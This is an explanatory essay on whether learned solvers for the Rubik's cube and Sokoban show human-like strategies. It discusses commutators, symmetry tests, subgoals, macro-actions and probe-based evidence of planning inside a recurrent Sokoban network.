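Every twist of the cube moves four edge pieces and four corner pieces, as *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics* (2011) notes in explaining how optimal solvers estimate distances. R moves the eight pieces on the right face. F R F' also moves exactly eight. To see why, write a(p) for the place to which move a sends the piece at place p. If b sends the piece at p to q, then the sequence aba⁻¹ sends

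$$a^{-1}(p) \;\to\; p \;\to\; q \;\to\; a^{-1}(q).$$

Each cycle of pieces under a move sequence b becomes a cycle of the same length under its conjugate aba⁻¹. For example, R moves four corners in one cycle and four edges in another, and so does F R F'.

The conjugate changes which pieces move. R moves the edge between the front and right faces and the corner directly below it. F R F' leaves both of these in place and moves the front face's top edge and top-left corner instead. A solver can use this to protect a finished pair of pieces, so the two papers are right that conjugates help to choose what moves. But a conjugate of a single turn still moves eight of the cube's 20 movable pieces, as many as the turn alone.

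To move fewer pieces, a solver needs a *commutator*, a sequence of the form aba⁻¹b⁻¹. *Solving Large Rubik's Cubes within a Factor of 2.37 + o(1) of Optimal* (Mrzyglocki, Rokicki and colleagues, 2026) proves that a commutator moves only pieces that pass through layers turned by both a and b. If only a moves a piece, a⁻¹ returns it to its place. The benefit is small with single quarter turns, because F R F' R' moves seven pieces instead of eight. It becomes large when a and b have only one piece in common.

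Expert solvers use the sequence L' B L F' L' B' L F, which Allen, Katz and colleagues (2020) list as a swap of three corners in *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects*. The first three moves, L' B L, are a conjugate that on its own moves eight pieces, only one of which is on the front face. The whole sequence is the commutator of this conjugate and F'. Because the conjugate and F' overlap in only one piece, the commutator moves three corners and leaves the rest of the cube unchanged.

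Counting triplets cannot distinguish these cases. Three of the six triplets in the corner swap are conjugates, and so are both triplets in F R F' R', but a conjugate in an otherwise unrelated sequence adds just as much to the total. Counting four-move sequences would at least catch the shortest commutators. These make up 12 × 8/12⁴, or about 0.5%, of random four-move sequences, though the optimal solver would again provide a better baseline than random moves. Neither paper reports this count.

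The optimal solver is further evidence against the claim that conjugates are necessary, because it solves every cube while using them about as often as expected without any preference for them. A solver with good estimates of the distance to the goal does not need to keep finished pieces in place. It can move a corner that looks solved if that brings the cube closer to the goal.

Moves that change few stickers matter much more to a solver that judges progress by the number of correct stickers. Allen and colleagues tested this with a simple search that always explored the position with the fewest wrong stickers. With quarter turns alone, the search solved none of 100 hard cubes within 2 million positions. Each quarter turn changes 20 of the 48 stickers that can move, so it often undoes earlier progress. When the researchers added 576 longer sequences that a program had chosen for changing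 few stickers, the search solved every cube, after about 171,000 positions on average. It needed about 30,000 with 576 variations of expert sequences, and it solved none with random sequences of the same lengths.

Chervov, Obozov and colleagues (2026), in *CayleyPy RL*, give the same reason for the success of similar methods in a 2023 programming contest: when each available move changes only a few positions, the number of misplaced pieces is a fair guide to the true distance from the solved state. People likewise can see which pieces are solved but cannot estimate how many moves remain. This approach produces long solutions, however, and those that Allen and colleagues found averaged more than 300 moves, even with the expert sequences.

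Three-move patterns are also much shorter than the sequences people learn. According to *Universality in Collective Intelligence on the Rubik's Cube* (2025), the shared repertoire of competitive solvers has grown to several hundred commonly used sequences, each linked to an arrangement that the solver recognises. The six expert sequences in Allen and colleagues' experiment are eight to 24 quarter turns long. A long sequence that recurs whenever a particular arrangement comes up would be evidence that a network had found something comparable, but a triplet count does not record the arrangement.

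### Mirrored cubes

Agostinelli and colleagues also checked whether DeepCubeA's solutions were symmetric. They reflected each test cube from left to right and had DeepCubeA solve it again. Any solution to the original cube also solves the reflected cube if each move is replaced by its mirror image, such as R by L' and F by F'. DeepCubeA returned the exact mirror image of its first solution for 58.30% of the cubes. In 69.54% of the remaining pairs, the two solutions had the same length.

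The optimal solver returned mirrored solutions for 74.50% of the cubes. When a cube has only one shortest solution, an optimal solver must return the mirror image of that solution for the reflected cube, even if it makes no use of symmetry. Its solutions can fail to mirror each other only when a cube has several shortest solutions. Much of DeepCubeA's 58.30% could arise in the same way, so the percentage alone is not evidence that the network has learned about reflection.

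A rough calculation suggests that optimal solutions alone don't explain how often DeepCubeA's solutions to a cube and its reflection match. DeepCubeA finds a shortest solution for 60.3% of the original cubes. If its solutions matched only when both were optimal, and then only as often as the optimal solver's do, at most 0.603 × 0.745, or about 45%, would match. The actual figure is higher, so DeepCubeA must either repeat many of its longer solutions in mirrored form or choose more consistently than the optimal solver between equally short solutions. In either case, its network probably gives similar estimates for a cube and its reflection.

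Even this does not require a concept of symmetry. A cube and its reflection are the same distance from solved, and random scrambling produces both equally often, so any network that learns the distances well will give them almost the same estimate. DeepCubeA's network does so imperfectly. DeepCubeA's solutions to a cube and its reflection differ in length for about 13% of cubes, whereas with a perfectly symmetric network, only tie-breaking in the search could make the solutions differ. A more direct test would compare the network's estimates for the two cubes before any search begins.

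Designers can also build symmetry into a solver. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the cube's 24 rotations, but not its reflections, by converting all rotated versions of a position to a single standard one. Success rose from 98.7% to 99.3% on the ordinary cube and from 61.7% to 97.0% on the 4×4×4 cube. With ordinary training, a solver evidently learns enough of the symmetry for the smaller puzzle, but on the larger one it does far better when it does not have to learn rotated positions separately.

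### Later solvers

Cube solvers have improved a great deal since 2019, partly through methods that don't use reinforcement learning. Takano (2021), in *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, trained a network to predict the last scrambling move from a scrambled cube. Undoing the predicted moves one by one leads back towards the solved cube. The method, EfficientCube, uses no reward or cost-to-go function. It works because any particular short scramble is more likely to occur by chance than any particular long one, so the most likely way back tends to be short. With a *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each depth, it found shortest solutions for 69.6% of DeepCubeA's test cubes.

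Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, trained networks to predict how many random moves had produced a position. Their solver reached 98.4% on the same cubes and was the first learned solver to handle the 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 versions. Much of the improvement came from search. One of their networks found shortest solutions for 75.4% of the cubes when the search kept about 262,000 positions at each depth, and for 97.3% when it kept 64 times as many. In March 2026, *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* reported a method that takes 1.74 seconds per cube, compared with 6.19 for Chervov and colleagues' solver. It runs its network once for each position instead of once for each of the position's twelve neighbours.

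This progress makes pattern counts harder to interpret as evidence of learning. A fully optimal solver can choose only among equally short solutions, so as a solver approaches 100% optimality, it has less room for move patterns of its own. Its share of conjugates should therefore end up near the optimal solver's 9%. If so, the stronger solver would show less of the pattern that the earlier papers treated as acquired knowledge.

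Chervov and colleagues also found that networks trained on different random scrambles typically return different solutions to the same cube, so they ran 26 networks and kept the shortest solution. Pattern counts may therefore vary between training runs too, and another run of DeepCubeA might have produced a different share of conjugates.

No later study appears to have repeated either the triplet count or the mirror test. Repeating them would be most informative on a solver that uses no search, since its move patterns could only come from the network or the puzzle. Lin and Liang (2024), in *Solving Rubik's Cube Without Tricky Sampling*, built one for the 2×2×2 cube, which has only corner pieces. They trained a policy with a reward based on a second network's estimate of the remaining distance, plus a bonus for solving the cube. Without search, the policy solved more than 99.4% of 50,000 test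 cubes. The 2×2×2 cube has few enough positions for a computer to find every shortest solution, so researchers could compare each of the policy's conjugates with all the equally short alternatives.

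## Partly solved positions as milestones and subgoals

A count of three-move patterns doesn't show how much of the cube is solved when each pattern occurs. DeepCube often completes a 2×2×2 corner block about halfway through its solutions. According to McAleer and colleagues, it then uses conjugates to join neighbouring edge and corner pieces into pairs, moves the pairs to their final places, and finishes the cube. They illustrate this with a single solve, in which the block is complete at move 17 of 30. They don't report how many of the 640 solutions follow this sequence, and they don't compare it with another solver's.

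They liken the pairing of edges and corners to the way expert speed-cubers work. Most experts use CFOP, a method named after its four steps: a cross on one face, the first two layers, the orientation of the last layer's pieces, and their permutation. *Structured Task Solving via Modular Embodied Intelligence* (2025) notes that CFOP is optimised for speed, not for the fewest moves. In the second step, the solver joins a corner to its matching edge and inserts the pair next to the cross. The first pair completes a 2×2×2 block, because two edges of the cross are in place beside it. The comparison is therefore reasonable, although speed-cubers build the cross before any block.

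A year later, Pierre Baldi, who co-wrote the papers on DeepCube and its successor, DeepCubeA, took nearly the opposite view of the newer program. He told Brian Bell of the University of California, Irvine that fast human solvers take about 50 moves and DeepCubeA about 20. From this he guessed that the program's form of reasoning is "completely different from a human's".

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. A 20-move solution can form a corner block along the way, and two solvers can form the same block for different reasons. Both statements are based only on the solutions, not on the network's internals. The claim about blocks is more specific, so it is easier to test.

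### Blocks that every solution contains

A corner block consists of one corner piece and the three edges next to it, all in place around the fixed centres. Each block touches three of the cube's six faces. A single quarter turn always leaves intact the four blocks on the side opposite the turned face. Turns of two adjacent faces, such as F and R, leave two blocks intact, and turns of two opposite faces leave none.

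How far back from the end would finished blocks appear without any strategy? A given block survives *k* random turns untouched with probability (1/2)ᵏ, since each turn has an even chance of missing it. Correcting for cases in which several blocks survive together, the chance that at least one does is

$$P(k) = \frac{8}{2^k} - \frac{12}{3^k} + \frac{6}{6^k}.$$

| Random turns from solved | Chance of an untouched block |
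|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 11% |
| 8 | 3% |
| 13 | 0.1% |

A block that appears in the last three or four moves is therefore not evidence of a subgoal. The block in McAleer and colleagues' example appeared earlier, with 13 moves remaining. If a large share of DeepCube's solutions had a finished block that early, random turns could not explain it. Neither could coincidence, because a particular block is in place in a thoroughly scrambled cube with probability 1/(24 × 24 × 22 × 20), or about one in 250,000. But a solver's last 13 moves are not random turns, and shortest solutions might contain early blocks more often than this table suggests.

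Even if DeepCube does tend to build blocks, that would explain only part of how it finds short solutions. With one block in place, the other pieces can still be in about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ arrangements. A solver that keeps the block intact by turning only the three faces that do not touch it has about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sequences of up to 13 moves, so it could solve fewer than one in 10,000 of those arrangements that quickly. The illustrated solve had 13 moves left after move 17, so either the rest of the cube was already unusually well arranged at that point, or DeepCube broke the block again before finishing.

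### A test of the claim

To settle the matter, a researcher could count the intact corner blocks after every move in each of the 640 solutions, then do the same for shortest solutions to the same cubes and for random scrambles of matching length played backwards. The solutions are best aligned by moves remaining, since a 30-move solution and a 21-move solution reach their halfway points at different distances from the goal. If blocks appear earlier in DeepCube's solutions than in both comparison sets, that would be a pattern specific to that solver.

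Another comparison would check whether DeepCube completes blocks earlier than other sets of one corner piece and three edges. There are 1,760 such sets, of which only eight form a block, and each is equally likely to be in place in a well-scrambled cube. If DeepCube completed scattered sets as early as blocks, a person looking at the solutions might still notice only the blocks. Turns of a few faces leave blocks intact more often than scattered sets, so the fair measure is how much more DeepCube's solutions favour blocks than the shortest solutions do.

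The first half of each solution matters most for this test. On 100 cubes scrambled with only 15 moves, McAleer and colleagues found that DeepCube matched the length of an optimal solver's solution 74% of the time, and both had a median of 13 moves. Once a cube is that close to solved, DeepCube's moves probably look much like an optimal solver's, so any preference of its own should show up in the moves leading to the block. (That optimal solver counted a half turn as one move, whereas DeepCube counts two. The test would need one that counts quarter turns.)

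A positive result would still not show whether the block is a subgoal, meaning a position that the network represents and works towards. To test this, a researcher could collect pairs of cubes that are equally far from solved, where only one cube in each pair has a finished block. If the network uses blocks as a measure of progress, it should rate the cube with the block as closer to solved. If it rates the two equally, the blocks are more likely a by-product of good distance estimates. The test involves no search, so it would also distinguish a bias towards blocks in the network from one produced by the tree search.

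### Why short solutions may avoid human stages

Zawalski and colleagues give typical solution lengths for programmed versions of two human methods and for Kociemba's method, which Herbert Kociemba designed for computers.

| Method | Typical number of moves |
|---|---|
| Layer by layer | 150–200 |
| CFOP | about 100 |
| Kociemba's two-stage method | 20–40 |
| DeepCubeA | about 21.5 |

Under DeepCube's reward, a 22-move solution earns −20 and a 150-move solution earns −148. In DeepCubeA, finishing a layer should lower the estimated distance to the solved state only if it reduces the true distance.

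Solutions close to the shortest possible probably also contain fewer familiar sequences for a more basic reason, which is that they have little room for repetition. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) points out that on puzzles like the cube, no sequence of moves solves two different positions. A solver therefore needs a different solution for each of the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and telling them apart takes about 65 bits (yes-or-no choices). Each move is one of twelve, so it can carry at most 3.6 bits. A 21.5-move solution can carry 77 bits, and at least 85% of that must go to identifying the position. A 150-move solution can carry 538 bits, so up to 88% of it can be repetition, such as familiar sequences that the solver reuses.

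People accept the extra moves because solving in stages leaves less to memorise. Once the first two layers are complete, the last layer can be in 62,208 arrangements, and a solver who wanted to finish in a single step would need to know what to do in each. CFOP first orients the pieces, which can be twisted and flipped in 216 ways, and then permutes them, which leaves 288 cases. The two steps cover all 62,208 arrangements (216 × 288) with 504 cases (216 + 288). Symmetry reduces these to 57 and 21 sequences, which a dedicated person can memorise. However, the first step ignores the second, so the solver often makes moves that a combined solution would avoid. A neural network with millions of weights has much less need to accept extra moves in order to save memory.

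Solving the cube in stages does not have to make the solution long. Kociemba's method, as McAleer and colleagues describe it, first brings the cube into a smaller subgroup, a set of positions that can be solved with a restricted set of moves, and then solves it from there. Here, four of the faces may make only half turns. About 2 × 10¹⁰ positions qualify, or one in 2.2 billion. As with the last layer, the first stage leaves far fewer positions to handle, but on a scale that suits a computer. *CubeTR* (2021) lists Thistlethwaite's algorithm, which passes through a longer chain of subgroups, as a similar approach.

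Kociemba's halfway position does not fit the human idea of a partly solved cube well. Every corner and edge is correctly oriented, by a convention that few casual solvers know, but none needs to be in its place. A researcher who looked only for blocks and layers would miss it. Finding the position can also be meaningless, since a cube one turn from solved always satisfies the condition along at least one axis. A search for milestones in DeepCubeA's solutions should therefore include positions like this one, with the same baselines as for blocks.

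Solution lengths weakly suggest that DeepCube has no fixed stages. The middle half of Kociemba's solution lengths on the 640 cubes spanned only three moves, which McAleer and colleagues attributed to the method's systematic approach. DeepCube's lengths varied much more, although it matched or beat Kociemba on 55% of the cubes. A solver without fixed stages would produce such variation, but so would any solver whose search sometimes runs out of time before it finds a short solution.

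Networks can learn to recognise the stages of human solving methods if their training examples contain them. Zawalski and colleagues used imitation rather than reinforcement learning to train a network to predict the remaining number of moves from a mixture of layer-by-layer, CFOP, Kociemba and reversed random solutions. For fully scrambled cubes, its estimates ranged from 14 to 90 moves. About a fifth of the way into a layer-by-layer or CFOP solution, once the layer pattern became visible, the estimate jumped to nearly 100.

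This estimate roughly predicts what the human-style solver would do next, but it is far too high as a measure of distance to the solution, since no cube is more than 26 quarter turns from solved. The network had learned to associate a growing layer with a long solution. Search programs that examined one move at a time therefore avoided such positions, because reaching them meant some 30 moves of worsening estimates. Programs that jumped between proposed subgoals could cover the same distance with about five subgoals of six moves each. When Zawalski and colleagues trained on layer-by-layer solutions alone, the contradiction disappeared and the best one-move search did as well as the best subgoal method.

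### Adding move sequences to the action set

If outcome-only training does not reliably produce human stages, designers can give the learner some of the machinery. A simple option is to add useful move sequences, known as macro-actions, to the list of moves. This shortens solutions but gives the learner more options to consider at every step. Li and colleagues measure the two sides of this trade-off. Their *learning difficulty* is

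$$J_{\text{learn}} = |A| \cdot \overline{d},$$

where |*A*| is the number of available actions and *d̄* is the average length of the shortest solution. Their *exploration difficulty* is the average of −log *q*(*s*), where *q*(*s*) is the probability that random actions solve position *s* before the attempt ends.

In the three-letter puzzle, these can move in opposite directions. Suppose we add an action M that performs LRL, so that M solves CBA in one step. For the exploration figures below, each attempt has a 50% chance of stopping before every action, and M counts as a solution only if it ends at ABC.

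| | L and R | L, R and M |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortest solution | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Learning difficulty | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Exploration difficulty | 2.20 | 2.02 |

M makes it easier to reach the goal by chance but harder to learn the best action in every position. Li and colleagues prove more generally that such skills are better suited to exploration than to learning from existing experience, and that fixed sequences can make either one worse. In tests on four environments, including the 2×2×2 cube and the eight-tile sliding puzzle, a combination of the two measures predicted well how much experience four learning algorithms needed. Added sequences helped less where solutions were harder to compress, which counts against using them to find short solutions to the cube.

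The number of sequences matters too. With the cube's quarter turns alone, the learning difficulty is about 12 × 21, or 250. With the 576 sequences that Allen and colleagues added, it would be at least 588, even if every cube were one action from solved. Their result concerned search, so this doesn't count against it, but a reinforcement learner would probably do better with a short list of sequences.

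Allen and colleagues use an idea from Richard Korf's 1985 work to explain why the sequences worked. Subgoals are *serialisable* if a solver can achieve them in some order without undoing those it has already achieved. Placing pieces one at a time is not serialisable with single quarter turns, because each turn disturbs eight pieces, but it is nearly serialisable with sequences that leave most of the cube unchanged. The stages of a human method depend on such sequences, and a learner that lacks them has little reason to complete a layer early.

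*Solving general Twisty Puzzles with Reinforcement Learning and automatic Algorithm Generation*, Jost's 2025 master's thesis at the Technical University of Dresden, brought this idea to reinforcement learning. Jost's program automatically generates move sequences for a given puzzle and adds them to the agent's actions, and the agent learns when to use them. The sequences make it possible to train with a dense reward, which gives feedback throughout a solve and not only at the end. Jost reports that the resulting strategies are more interpretable than those of earlier learned solvers, and that training on the Rubik's Cube takes significantly less computing.

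This system does not need people to supply the sequences, which is an advance over teaching a program a human method. But the agent did not discover the sequences through reinforcement learning, and because it received a dense reward, it was not trained on outcomes alone. Both the sequences and the dense reward favour solutions that a person can follow. To find out how much the agent itself contributes, one could keep the sequences and reward only the solved cube, or keep the dense reward and replace the sequences with random ones of the same length.

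### Systems that propose their own subgoals

A subgoal specifies a state to reach rather than the actions to take, as a macro-action does. Demin and Ponomaryov (2022), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery*, built an agent that finds subgoals and stores them as readable rules, without a neural network. The agent must pick up items of several types in a fixed order on a small grid. A rule such as "if item 3 is on the right, turn right and move" often fails, because the agent cannot pick up item 3 before item 2. The program searches for states that, once reached, make its rules more successful. It then adds a term to its vocabulary, in effect "has item 2", and rewrites its rules to use it.

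The subgoals are easy to interpret because the designers chose to express them in a language of rules, and they are easy to find because the task allows only one order. A cube solver has no required order, so it could place the last layer's pieces first or leave every piece out of place until the last few moves.

Sokoban lies between the two, since some boxes block the way for others. In *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks*, Pastukhov (2025) trained a six-level system called HalfWeg. Its lowest level plans four moves, and each higher level plans twice as many as the one below, up to 128 at the top. Given a starting position and a target, a level proposes a *landmark*, a position to reach halfway. The level below plans a route to the landmark, a simulator carries out the moves, and the same lower level plans a second route from wherever the first one ended.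 Lower levels divide each route in the same way until only four-move plans remain.

During training, the system tries 100 random intermediate positions for each problem and keeps the plan that ends closest to the target. The landmark network then learns to predict the positions that the best plans passed through. Pastukhov built in the halving, the number of levels, the plan lengths, the simulator and a reward based on distance to the target. The system learned which positions to propose as landmarks and how to move between them. The recursion was therefore part of the design, although Pastukhov writes that deep recursive decomposition can emerge purely from learning.

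A single call to the top level solved 12.9% of unseen levels with four boxes. A target must specify the final position of the player as well as the boxes, and trying 36 final positions for the player raised the figure to 46%. Adding a search that made 36,000 calls per level raised it to 90.2%. The solutions were long, averaging 100 steps on another set of four-box levels, compared with 22 for the solutions from the program that generated those levels.

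HalfWeg's landmarks are subgoals by construction, because the lower levels aim for them, but that does not make them human-like. Pastukhov found the landmarks easy to interpret at the two lowest levels, where an example shows the boxes moving one by one. However, these landmarks are only four or eight moves ahead, and Sokoban lets the player push only one box at a time, so any accurate prediction over that distance would look much the same. Interpretable landmarks at the higher levels, 32 or 64 moves ahead, would be better evidence that the system had learned to divide a puzzle as a person might.

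Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, first used a network with no built-in component for subgoals. They trained it to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a certain order, either on a grid or as a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels. On the grid, linear probes could still decode from the network's activations which subgoal the expert was pursuing, and their confidence increased as the expert's path revealed more about that subgoal.

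The researchers then trained a small linear change to the activations for each subgoal. Applied halfway through the network's layers, one change after another in the right order, these made the network complete longer tasks with subgoals in new combinations. The researchers used the true subgoal labels to train the changes and to decide when to apply each one. To remove the need for labels, they froze the network and attached a second one, the metacontroller, which produces a code *z* for the current change and updates it by

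$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}.$$

A β near 0 keeps the old code, and a β near 1 replaces it with a newly proposed one. During training, the metacontroller had access to the whole recording, including what the expert did later. It learned to keep β near 0 for long stretches and to switch almost exactly when the expert turned to a new subgoal.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, with one reward for completing a whole sequence of subgoals. Random sampling from the pretrained network succeeded only about once in a million attempts, and standard reinforcement learning made no progress within a million episodes. When the learner chose among the metacontroller's codes instead of single actions, it reached a high success rate. The original network had to stay frozen. When the researchers trained it together with the metacontroller, the combined system usually switched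 once at the start and never again, and later reinforcement learning almost always failed.

The network thus represented subgoals that nobody had labelled, and reinforcement learning recombined them. The subgoals themselves came from the recorded experts, who were already moving from one to the next, so representing them helped the network predict what the experts would do. A cube network trained only to reach the solved position has no experts to imitate, and the shortest solutions it approaches need not be organised around subgoals.

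## Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

A network that plays Sokoban without a simulator can look ahead only through the calculations it makes between moves. Several teams have searched for plans in those calculations, mostly in DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019 in *An investigation of model-free planning*.

DRC takes the board as input and produces a probability for each move, along with an estimate of future reward. In between are three layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update the memory at one square, a layer combines information from that square and its eight neighbours. Each number changes according to

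$$c_{\text{new}} = f\,c_{\text{old}} + i\,u,$$

where *u* is a newly computed value between −1 and 1, and *f* and *i* are "gates" between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the same information. If *f* is near 1 and *i* is near 0, the memory stays as it was. If *f* is near 0 and *i* is near 1, the new value replaces it. Whatever the network works out before one move can therefore still be in memory before the next.

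Before each move, the network runs its three layers in order three times, feeding the top layer's output back to the bottom layer after each round. These nine layer updates let information travel about nine squares per move, and a summary of the whole board reaches every square faster. The design includes no search procedure and no built-in representation of a route.

### Signs of planning in behaviour

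The DeepMind researchers judged whether an agent plans by what it can do, because they worried that a definition based on mechanism might exclude a network that imitated a planning program almost perfectly. They looked for the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from limited data, and do better with more time to compute.

DRC did well on all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a more conventional image-processing network with about 25 times as many weights. It was trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When trained on only 10,000 different levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels, while a one-layer version did 33.5 points worse. Holding the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level raised its success rate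 by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker DRC had failed ten times in a row. A simpler network whose memory was not laid out as a grid gained nothing from the extra time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found a similar benefit from thinking time. Six steps of it raised the success rate by 4.7%, and harder levels, with longer solutions, benefited more. On levels where placing the first box can block the rest, the agent without thinking time pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early. The six extra steps prevented this mistake.

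The trained agent also appears to delay some moves to gain time for planning. In this version of the game it has to move at every step, so it cannot wait, but it sometimes walks in a loop and returns to the same position before making a push it can't undo. Every step of the loop incurs a small penalty. Two results from Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the loops serve this purpose. The plans they decoded from the network changed 60% faster during loops than at other times. They also trained an agent that could stay still for a smaller penalty than moving. It replaced more of its looping with waiting, while the total number of wasted steps stayed the same. Training had apparently made the extra time worth the penalty.

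### How habits could explain the same behaviour

An agent could do all of this without a plan. Suppose the network marks every target that still needs a box, and the mark spreads outwards along the corridors by about a square per round. A fixed rule could then stop the agent from blocking the entrance to a marked corridor. The agent would play better after a pause because the marks would have had time to spread. Training could teach it to walk in loops to gain that time, and it would cope with extra boxes because the rule doesn't depend on their number. But it would not represent the route any box was going to take.

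Bush and colleagues tested the agent on levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another box beside a target at its entrance. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. For each of four corridor lengths, they made 80 levels and measured how much thinking time the agent needed to solve at least half of them.

| Corridor length (squares) | Thinking steps needed |
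|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

For every four squares added to the corridor, the agent needed about one more step, or three more rounds of computation. Bush and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent searches back from the end of the corridor. The result fits that account well, but spreading marks would also take longer to travel down a longer corridor. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers had to look for the routes themselves.

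### Reading routes square by square

Bush and colleagues separately tested each of their three conditions for planning. They used probes to check whether a DRC agent forms sequences of future actions, followed the decoded plans over time to see whether the agent evaluates them, and altered the activations to see whether the plans influence its actions. The agent had trained for 250 million steps and solved 97.3% of new levels.

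They guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of facts about individual squares, because what happens on a square depends only on its neighbours. They chose two concepts. *Agent approach direction* records which way the agent will be moving when it next enters a square, and *box push direction* records which way it will next push a box off that square. The label is "never" if the event won't happen again in the level. In a straight corridor of five squares, with the player at the left end and a target at the right, the labels would be:

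| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | player | empty | box | empty | target |
| Agent approach direction | never | right | right | right | never |
| Box push direction | never | never | right | right | never |

After the player steps onto square 2, the agent label there changes to "never" because the player will not enter that square again. The labels describe what this particular agent goes on to do, so researchers can fill them in only after the level ends.

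Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The smallest probes have 160 weights each and read the activations at a single square, while larger ones read a 3×3 patch. The table gives macro F1 scores calculated from the researchers' figures for each label.

| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
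| Agent approach, 3×3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3×3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Adding the neighbouring squares to a probe's input doubles its score on the raw board but improves it little on the network's activations, so most of the network's information about a square's future is stored at that square. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar result for their own DRC on hard levels, where a probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

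The decoded arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, often within the first few steps of a level. Some arrows are wrong or missing, more often on the agent's path than on the boxes' paths. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then fits the agent's movements to that plan.

They also tested whether the network instead stores a list of its next moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes with 10,240 weights to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead from all the activations in a layer. These probes did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. The plan is more like a map of routes than a list of moves, so where two paths cross, it may not show which one the agent will take first.

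### Does the network evaluate its plans?

In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues paused the agent for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds, and decoded its plan after each round. The macro F1 score, which compares the decoded plan with what the agent eventually did, rose over the rounds in all three layers. The rise shows that the plan was settling but not necessarily improving, since even a bad plan would score perfectly if the agent carried it out.

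The corridor levels provide better evidence of improvement. In several examples with the longest corridor, the decoded path at first had the agent pushing the nearer box onto the entrance target. During the pause, another path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the plan changed, and the agent pushed the nearer box out of the way instead. Without the pause, the agent failed all of these examples. The spreading marks described above would not leave a connected path that the agent then followed.

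In other examples, the network changed the routes of boxes. In one hand-made level, it first routed a box through a short corridor, where the box would have cut the player off from another part of the level. A few rounds later, it had switched to a longer route. In another level, it had routed two boxes to the same target, although one of them could not reach any other target. The network kept that box's route and sent the other box elsewhere.

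Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during a level to control exactly when a plan became bad. After a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found another in all five of their published examples. After they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in only three of five. The researchers conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops working on them. It also formed routes on boards with no player, though it sometimes lost them after many steps.

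The researchers chose these examples, mostly from levels built to make the plans easy to see, and did not report how often such revisions happen in ordinary play. They describe the process as a search that works forward from boxes and backward from targets in parallel, based mainly on looking at decoded plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues were more doubtful about search. They define search as generating several plans, predicting how each will turn out and picking the one with the highest value. They saw their network form one route for a box and later replace it, but they found no sign that it represented alternative plans at the same time or gave each a value. The benefit of thinking time also did not depend on how many positions a standard search program had to examine to solve the level. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not search in this sense.

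The disagreement is partly about what counts as evaluation. A traveller who keeps one route in mind and repairs it whenever a stretch turns out to be impassable evaluates a plan without comparing it with another. The examples suggest that DRC evaluates plans in at least this sense. They don't show whether it predicts the consequences of a push or applies learned rules that erase unworkable parts of a route. Answering that requires following the computation through the weights, as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) does.

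### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

To test whether the decoded plans influence the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels that can be solved by a short route or a long one. In one set, the agent chooses between two paths to the area with the boxes. In the other, it can push a box to a target by two routes. Each set has 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

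The researchers intervened by adding the probe's "never" vector at the squares along the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent set off along it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors.

| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
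|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results are strongest in the third layer. They are much weaker for box routes in the first layer, where the gap between probe vectors and random ones is only 25 points. The plan decoded after an intervention also tended to show the long route, so the intervention seems to have worked by changing the plan, not just by disrupting the next move.

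Success rates varied widely among the random vectors. For the agent's path in the third layer, the five sets of random vectors had a mean success rate of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have succeeded on more than two thirds of the levels. Diverting the agent from its usual path is evidently sometimes easy, perhaps because any large disturbance along the short path makes the long one more attractive. Random vectors almost never redirected a box through the third layer, so the 80.6% success rate for boxes there is arguably more impressive than the 98.8% for the agent.

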